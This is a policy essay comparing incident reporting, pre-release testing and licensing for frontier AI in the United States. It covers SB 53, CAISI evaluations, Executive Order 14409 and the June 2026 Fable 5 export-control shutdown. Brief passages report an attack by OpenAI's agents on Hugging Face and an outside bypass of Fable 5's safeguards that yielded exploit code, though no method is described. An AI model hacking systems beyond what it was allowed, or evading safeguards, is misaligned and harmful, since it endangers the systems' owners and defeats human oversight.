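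*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the website of the software company Emergent, says instead that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. Reuters is the better source because it drew on the administration's statement about the meeting. Who gets the protection matters because a hacked power company and the developer whose model hacked it have opposite interests in who pays. In either case, a recommendation to federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or actions by states.

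By early December the administration had announced no finished reporting system, deadline or penalty.

### Disclosing how AI develops AI

Incident reports and training thresholds do not cover the everyday work inside a laboratory. On October 26, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group. The framework would give the government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models by requiring companies to disclose how they use it.

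This information is useful because developers increasingly hand research to their own models. If AI agents write the training code, design the experiments and check the results, a company could improve its models faster than officials expect from its spending on chips. People might also understand less of what goes into each new model. Officials could not learn about either change from a report that a company plans a training run of 10^26 operations.

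SB 53 addresses the use of models in a developer's own research only through the summaries of risk from internal use. A developer can comply without stating how much of its research its models perform. Anthropic itself has proposed disclosing such measures, which suggests that they are practical to collect.

The answers would be difficult to compare. One company might count lines of code written by AI, while another counted research tasks completed without human help, and the first figure could be very high even if people still made every important decision. A rule would have to define a common measure and keep many of the answers confidential, because competitors would value knowing how a laboratory automates its research. The confidential reports made under the 2023 duty are a workable model for this.

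### Federal efforts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and limit the funds where those rules might make them less effective. The recommendation puts pressure on states but leaves their laws in force.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defense bill failed that December. Trump then signed his order on a national policy framework for AI, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones.

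The December order called for the Commerce Department's list to include laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

Neither route looks easy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and an agency can override one only with power Congress has given it. Congress created the commission to regulate communications such as telephone, radio and cable, so its authority over a developer's safety plans is doubtful. The constitutional argument is more plausible against the published frameworks than against confidential incident reports, because developers must state opinions in the frameworks, much as companies had to under the California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

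The state duties still stood at the end of November 2026, when Fischer and Presta wrote that American reporting requirements largely rely on state rules. Striking down those rules without a federal replacement would leave incident reporting dependent on the task force's demand and the companies' willingness to report. Any replacement from Congress will need support from Democrats, who, according to The Express Tribune, are preparing many AI bills for when they take control.

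California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. Developers may then choose to follow it instead, but one that does so and breaks the federal standard violates SB 53. If Michael's reporting system is strict enough, California could therefore make it enforceable against developers that opt in, even if the federal government leaves it voluntary.

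## What can a government achieve with reports alone?

Two papers from 2024, written while the federal reporting duty was in force, make the fullest case for reporting by AI developers. Both treat a report as the start of a process in which someone reads it and then acts.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect reports to alert officials and developers to new risks, push developers toward safer practices, and give policymakers enough information about the technology to regulate it well. Under their proposal, only the government would receive information about training runs, data and planned uses. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to other developers that filed their own reports. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the co-authors, so the proposal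 comes partly from the industry it would cover.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts and focuses on reports that a model has acquired a dangerous ability. A government coordinator would receive these reports and pass them to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. In one example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator and tightens its own security, and agencies use the model to find and repair the flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

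### Early warning of a training run

An official who learns in October that a company will start a large training run in January has time to ask about security, alert other agencies and arrange for experts to test the model.

Companies rarely volunteer such information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. Only IBM and Writer stated how much computation had gone into the final training run of their main model. The developers whose models probably took the most compute were the most secretive about it. AI21 Labs had published its figure in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025. Nine companies published some kind of roadmap, but a list of coming products would seldom reveal the size of a training run. A legal duty to report therefore gives the government information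 it cannot get from company websites.

An advance notice cannot show what a model will be able to do, so O'Brien and colleagues' system starts later, when there is evidence of an actual ability. They add that reporting an ability helps only if hostile governments and criminals either do not know about it or have no access to a model that has it. Otherwise attackers could use it before anyone had built defenses. Officials would need the advance notice to start preparing and the later report to know what to prepare for.

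The case for early warning is plausible, but no known example from the 2023 duty supports it.

### Who holds dangerous models, and how well they guard them

Officials who know where model weights are stored and how well they are guarded can privately warn a company with weak defenses, or share intelligence about its attackers.

Companies disclose some of this information when asked. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies with safety commitments to the White House had published nothing about protecting their model weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, partly because the researchers had asked. Those eight included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other details. The two studies covered different companies, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

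Public descriptions of a company's security have to stay general. Kolt and colleagues list details that a confidential report could add, including known vulnerabilities in the software used for training, the company's reasons for using it anyway, the locations of data centers, and full accounts of past break-ins. If every developer reported these details, an official could see which companies had fixed a shared flaw. But companies can report only what they know, so their reports would omit any break-ins they had not detected.

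Developers also use powerful models internally, where outsiders have little oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) identifies information developers should disclose about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They could publish some of it and report some privately to regulators. An official worried about a dishonest employee, or about a model acting on its own, needs to know who uses a model as well as who stores its weights.

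### Pressure to test and secure models

A company that has to describe its safety tests may run more of them, if only to avoid reporting that it ran none. Kolt and colleagues hope that a duty to report results would deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. But they also acknowledge that a company might test less rigorously if it has to hand over whatever it finds. The 2023 order did not prevent this. Officials could discourage it by asking companies which dangers they had not tested for, and why.

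Without a duty to report, companies publish much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index published results on capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Good capability scores attract customers, but a company that publishes evidence of risk may be sued.

The new laws in California and Europe offer some early evidence of what a legal duty changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The timing suggests that the laws led companies to write more, but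 it is weaker evidence that they changed their behavior.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested whether readers could tell when companies changed their commitments. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments, and checked each significant change against the company's explanation of the revision. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of the 392 significant changes. The figure was 30 percent when Zhu gave credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment that had changed. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had replaced a threshold set at about twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI research with one that gave no number.

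Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Disclosure did not visibly improve after California's law took effect. The share of changes not clearly identified was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before that date and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person checked Zhu's judgments independently. Other AI models often disagreed about whether a company had fully announced a change, but using their answers moved the main figures by only a few percentage points.

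To fix this, Zhu would require companies to list every significant change and its direction. California requires a company to justify a change, but the company can do so with a paragraph about its general approach that omits many of the changes it made.

Published promises do give outsiders something to hold a company to. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports on an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that said it would rate each new model from one to three on four risks, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under a different framework, which the watchdog says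 does not cover loss of control. The Midas Project could make this comparison only because OpenAI had to publish its framework.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a disclosure program Congress created in 1986, has a longer record. It requires large American manufacturing plants to report publicly each year how much of certain chemicals they release, but it doesn't limit the releases. Reported releases of more than 300 chemicals have fallen by over 45 percent since the program began, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a research proposal. The Transparency Policy Project credits disclosure with immediate and drastic cuts at some large companies.

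Researchers disagree about how much of the decline the law caused. The data include only plants covered by the law, so researchers cannot directly observe what would have happened without it. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Linda Bui studied petroleum refineries, linking each refinery's reported releases to census data on the plant and using differences between states' rules on toxic chemicals. Bui found that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but did not cause it alone. The study also examined rules on other pollutants, which matter because equipment installed to meet a limit on one pollutant can reduce others too.

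Some of the decline may reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases. The Transparency Policy Project notes that companies could estimate their releases by several methods and switch between them without notice. *What Do We Really Know* (2008) used data from Massachusetts to study another problem, the effect of reporting thresholds. A plant that reduces its use of a chemical from just above the threshold to just below it stops reporting, and its releases appear to drop to zero in the data.

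AI reports based on compute would be just as easy to misread. A drop in reported training runs above 10^26 operations might only mean that developers were training equally dangerous models with less compute.

### When disclosure is voluntary

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked voluntary disclosure through three editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted a report | Average score out of 100 |
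|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | None; researchers used public information | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 |

Much of the improvement in companies' scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2024 came from a change of method. The university team behind the index asked companies to fill in a report. Although the request had no legal force, companies published new information on an average of about 17 of the index's 100 items.

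The effect did not last. In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to take part and only seven agreed. The average score also fell, but this exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers made the index stricter and kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged. Still, some companies did withdraw information they had once published, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute.

Scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest, probably because business customers ask hard questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to reach the top. A government that relies on voluntary reporting will therefore learn most from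 companies whose customers already demand openness, which are mostly not the ones training the largest models.

### What confidential reports lose and gain

The TRI influences companies through the people who read it. In 1998 the government added several industries to the TRI, including fossil fuel power plants, and the amount of pollution reported jumped. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median house prices in the affected areas fell by 2 to 3 percent. Bui notes that earlier studies had found unusually poor stock returns for heavy polluters. Homeowners and investors who lose money have a reason to press a company to change.

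The 2023 federal reports were not public, so if a developer told BIS that it guarded its weights poorly, no customer, investor or journalist would find out. Officials had no power to require better security and would have had to rely on persuasion. Persuasion can be effective when it comes from a government that buys AI systems and controls exports, but it leaves no public record, so nobody can measure how often it works.

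In exchange, the government can expect more candid answers, including about failed tests and break-ins. How much more candid is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison of companies' answers under reporting-only rules with their answers under other rules.

Keeping reports confidential does not remove every reason to stay silent either. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a tester who finds that a model can work out nuclear secrets. The tester may have broken the law by receiving those secrets. Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbors", rules that protect a company from liability arising from what it reports.

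A government could recover some public pressure on companies by publishing totals, such as how many reported and how many had tested for each danger. BIS published no such totals from its 2024 survey.

### Evidence for later rules

Legislators often say they cannot regulate a danger that nobody has described to them. O'Brien and colleagues quote Representative Ted Lieu, who said that before legislating, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Governments can also miss a technology altogether. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models.

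California has made this benefit the main purpose of its law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended what it called "trust but verify", and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains how SB 53 applies this approach. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and having government bodies check it. Since working on the California report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

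It is too early to know whether the approach will succeed, because California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which has probably done more than any other episode so far to change the debate, did not come to light through a mandatory report.

Evidence also has to reach the people who write rules. California allows its attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. BIS's survey produced no public findings, so Congress had nothing from it to debate in public.

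### Officials who understand the technology

Officials who read developers' reports every few months, and question the people who prepared them, should come to understand AI better than officials who only read about it in the news. Kolt and colleagues compare these officials with aviation regulators, who can inspect new aircraft, and with financial regulators, who get early access to new products.

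They also list what an agency needs before it can learn much this way, including technical competence, good security, independence, and the money and authority to respond. Governments would have to develop this capacity. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that the bodies that might act as coordinator lacked the staff to sort a large volume of reports. There were also no settled standards for testing models, so staff would have had to judge for themselves which results were alarming.

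An agency can grow into such a role. The Transparency Policy Project recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency at first saw the TRI as burdensome paperwork, although the program later became a model for other disclosure policies. BIS had much less time to grow into the role, with only one survey and an unfinished rule.

### Cost, leaks and unread reports

Cost is a weak objection to reporting requirements for large developers. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to report on 100 items, and up to six weeks on request. Seven companies did so, and one of those that declined said its team was too busy. Two of the three highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, are startups far smaller than Google or OpenAI, so the leading developers can describe their models in detail too.

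Leaks are a more serious worry. O'Brien and colleagues report that companies fear poor security at outside organizations. Kolt and colleagues would limit the damage from a leak by splitting up the information. An incident report, for example, would describe the dangerous use without revealing the model's design, data or training methods. Cybersecurity and health agencies could receive different sets of answers. The government can reduce the risk further by requesting only details it plans to use.

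Under any disclosure law, reports may go unread. A company that fears punishment for not reporting has reason to report everything. O'Brien and colleagues point to the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. They recommend a common vocabulary for describing dangerous abilities and ranking their urgency, so that staff can find the reports that matter.

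The TRI shows how much analyzing reports can matter. *Information Disclosure Policy* compared state governments that passed on the raw figures for local plants with those that analyzed the figures and published their findings. Passing on the raw figures lowered the total weight of chemicals released but hardly affected health risks, while publishing analysis reduced health risks significantly. One likely reason is that a plant can improve its raw total by cutting a heavy but fairly harmless chemical, while an analyst will notice a small amount of something very poisonous. Raw answers from AI developers would also need analysis, because a long list of passed tests means little until somebody works out which tests were hard.

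### Does reporting lead to licensing?

Some opponents see reports as the first step toward a licensing system, and they have some reason to. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in how the United States governs advanced AI. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter SB 1047 instead of vetoing it in 2024.

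So far, though, the opposite has mostly happened. In California and New York, stricter proposals came first, and disclosure was the compromise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks state bills through June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed to win enough support, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Reason Foundation supports California's approach partly because it leaves companies more room to experiment than requiring approval before release would. A legislature that already has a reporting law can also cite it in response to calls for licensing.

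Worrying reports could strengthen the case for licensing, but reports showing that companies were controlling the dangers would weaken it. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) has not become a licensing system in almost four decades. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency have added chemicals and industries to it, but plants still only have to report their releases.

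## What does reporting leave out that testing or licensing supplies?

Under the 2023 order, a company could tell the government that its new model was dangerous and release it the same day. The order gave officials no way to act on that information. A testing or licensing law would let them act, though at different points in the model's life cycle.

### One dangerous model under three laws

Suppose a company decides in January to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Training lasts from March to May. The finished model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants and write programs that exploit them, but nobody will know this until somebody tests for it. The company wants to release the model in August.

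The table shows what officials would know and could do at each stage. The reporting column follows the 2023 order. The United States has no federal testing or licensing statute for AI models, so the other two columns assume typical statutes. The assumed licensing law covers both training and release.

| Stage | Reporting tier | Testing tier | Licensing tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** (January) | Officials know a large run is coming and how the company will secure it. They may ask questions. | Officials know about the run only if the law also requires notice. They may tell the company which tests to expect. | Officials know what the application describes. They may refuse permission or require better security first. |
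| **Training** (March to May) | Officials know what the company reports. They may ask more questions. | Officials may require tests of unfinished versions, if the law provides for them. | Officials may suspend the license if the company breaks its conditions. |
| **Testing** (June) | Officials see the results of whatever tests the company chose to run. They cannot count on the power to order others. | Officials see the results of a required test of hacking ability. They may reject a weak test and order a better one. | Officials see the results the company submits to get a release license. They may ask for more before deciding. |
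| **Release** (August) | Officials may not know the date. They cannot delay the release. | Officials know whether the company has met the standard. They may hold up the release where the law allows it. | The company cannot release the model until officials approve. |
| **After release** | Officials learn of harm from the next report or the news. They need another law to act. | Officials may require new tests after a major change or an incident. | Officials may suspend or withdraw the license. |

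In January, the model does not exist yet, so a licensing official knows no more about its abilities than a BIS official reading a report. The licensing official could require better security or refuse permission, but would have no evidence that this particular model would be dangerous.

The 2023 order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests. A company that never checked its model's hacking skills could file a complete and truthful report that did not mention them. NIST's guidance was supposed to help, but the order, as published in the Federal Register, required only that companies report a model's performance in "relevant" testing based on that guidance. It did not expressly require them to conduct any.

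Suppose the company tests the model thoroughly and reports that the model broke into 12 of 20 simulated plants. The order contained no standard for deciding whether 12 was too many. It also provided for no outside check, so officials would have had to trust the company's number unless the company let someone else repeat the test.

For the water plants, the lack of a waiting period might have mattered most. Thirty days between the test results and the release would have given the makers of the control software time to start repairing it. Under the 2023 duty, the company could release the model before officials had finished reading its report, and the quarterly schedule in BIS's proposed rule could have delayed that report by weeks.

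A licensing law has limits too. Withdrawing a license can stop a company from offering a model over the internet, but copies of the model will keep working if the company has published the weights or someone has stolen them.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI's agreements with AI companies provide the outside check that the 2023 order lacked. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see abilities that the safeguards would block for an ordinary user. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. In the example, CAISI might discover the model's hacking ability in June even if the company had missed it.

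NIST describes the testing agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a company could receive an alarming result and still release the model unchanged. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not cover every leading developer or require any public account of the tests.

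Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second voluntary route. Under the Federal Register text, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

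This would suit the water-plant model well. The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could catch an efficiently trained model that a compute trigger would miss. The clearinghouse could then use the 30 days to get the control software fixed. But the test covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

Participating companies also face uncertainty. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond and that a developer has little ability to challenge a designation based on classified evidence. On the government's side, the Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

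The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt those models. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers as an open question. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

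Keeping the exact test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on the test. That reason does not explain hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the kinds of model covered.

### Licenses for models and for exports

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the best-known American licensing proposal in September 2023, seven weeks before Biden's order. Their framework called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents.

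Congress did not adopt it. In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is closer to a testing law. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program before deploying them. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

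The federal government did write one licensing rule for models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers had not published the weights. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The company in the example could have offered its model to the American public without permission, but would generally have needed a license to send the weights to a Brazilian company.

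Licensing does not automatically include testing. The rule, for example, did not require a company to test a model for hacking or biological weapons before applying for a license. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

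### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Thirteen months later, the same department used export controls far more forcefully. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

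The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the comparison is the right one to make, because a bypass matters much less if people can get the same help from models already on the market.

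Testing before release did not protect Anthropic from the government's order to suspend access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

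Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

The government has published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security considers the most likely authority to be the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

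If that reading is right, the government already had the power to restrict a model while the 2023 reporting duty was in force. An official who read an alarming report in 2024 could have asked export control staff in the same agency, BIS, to act. But Biden's order did not connect the reports to that power or say when officials should use it.

Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because of a practical problem at Anthropic. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a water plant. Export rules also generally exclude published technology, so they would be harder to use against a developer that had already released its weights publicly.

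The dispute ended with Anthropic accepting a reporting duty. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, setting out what the company had agreed to do. It would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic therefore risked losing its best products if it failed to report, while the $10,000 fine for ignoring BIS's 2024 survey was trivial for a company of its size.

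### Is this already a licensing system?

On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company did not want this kind of government vetting to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a wider launch on July 8.

Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to "de facto" licensing, though no single step created such a system, because other companies saw what happened to Anthropic. On the right, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the June order a disguised preapproval regime and took the treatment of Fable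 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

Order 14409 does not legally establish a licensing regime. It disclaims any licensing requirement, and no known rule makes it unlawful to release a new model without permission. Just Security points out that the administration could not have required permits without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

In practice, the label is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, which now have good reason to wait for approval, but it is less accurate for other developers. A developer with no White House relationship could still release a model like the one in the example before any official had looked at it. The current arrangement gives officials much of a licensing agency's discretion over the companies they watch, but it does not ensure that they examine every dangerous model. It also lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that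 a licensing statute normally contains.

### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would add outside checks to the disclosure duties that states have adopted. It would apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations and add duties as a company grows.

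| Company's revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance |
| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The same, plus assessment by a federally licensed verification organization |

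Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the organizations that examine developers and give them a reason to be strict. An organization could lose its license if it approved models whose risks later proved inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

The bill also sets a standard, which the 2023 order did not. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The water-plant model, for example, could help thousands of utilities find and repair flaws in their own systems, and a verifier would have to weigh that against a small chance of poisoned water.

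Like the 2023 order's trigger, the bill's compute trigger would miss capable models that were trained efficiently. The provision on updating the thresholds lets the Commerce Department raise the figure as methods improve, but not lower it.

Anthropic's proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require leading developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

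In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

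Requiring a court's agreement would protect companies from orders like the one Anthropic received in June. It would also make the earlier stages more important, because officials would need persuasive test results by July to stop the water-plant model in August. Even then, a judge might reasonably ask whether a danger is imminent when nobody has used the model yet.

### Immature tests and delay

A serious objection to heavier regulation, illustrated by the June dispute, is that nobody agrees on how to interpret the test results. Anthropic notes that the industry has no consensus on how to rate the severity of a bypass, so governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would consider how much new capability a bypass provides, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how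 easy it is to find. Until officials have something like this, they may block a model over a trivial flaw or approve one with a serious flaw they did not know how to look for.

Reporting laws have the same problem, because officials who receive the results of weak tests will also draw the wrong conclusions. A testing law at least lets officials demand better tests. Congress could first require specific kinds of tests, have outsiders repeat some of them, and set any pass mark only after the results showed which scores predict real danger. That approach would have revealed the water-plant model's ability without requiring anyone to decide in advance how many simulated break-ins are too many.

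Delay is the other practical objection. RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned in June that federal limits on new models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A 30-day wait would have a modest effect. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 14 percent in 30 days. A rival several months behind would gain a little from each wait, but the waiting company could keep working on its next model.

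An open-ended wait would be much worse than a fixed one, because a company could not plan its launch. Delay also hurts customers, including those who use a model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. A statute could limit the harm by setting a deadline and allowing the release if officials miss it. Order 14409 caps the government's early access at 30 days but sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

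### Incumbents and political misuse

Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing is likely to become a "competitive moat" that shuts out new innovators, while standards developed by practitioners would adapt as the technology changes. A large company can afford lawyers and testing staff more easily than a new one, and officials may come to treat the large companies' methods as the only acceptable ones.

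High thresholds can spare smaller companies much of the cost of oversight. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and companies with that much money can afford an audit. Thresholds do less about the advantages of close ties to officials. When the government helps choose which "trusted partners" receive a powerful model first, those partners can gain a lead over competitors that never learn the criteria.

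The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions from it. Those concessions may serve the public at first and later restrict speech. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

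The Anthropic case has already raised such suspicions. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary and suspects that officials used regulation to hurt a company they disliked. No public evidence settles the motive, and the administration's secrecy makes the suspicion hard to refute. A confidential reporting duty could not have done comparable harm to a company out of favor.

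Supporters of a statutory blocking power reply that clear rules would restrain officials. Anthropic argued this on the day of the shutdown, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts". Conner wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role and put CAISI, which already evaluates models, in charge of testing.

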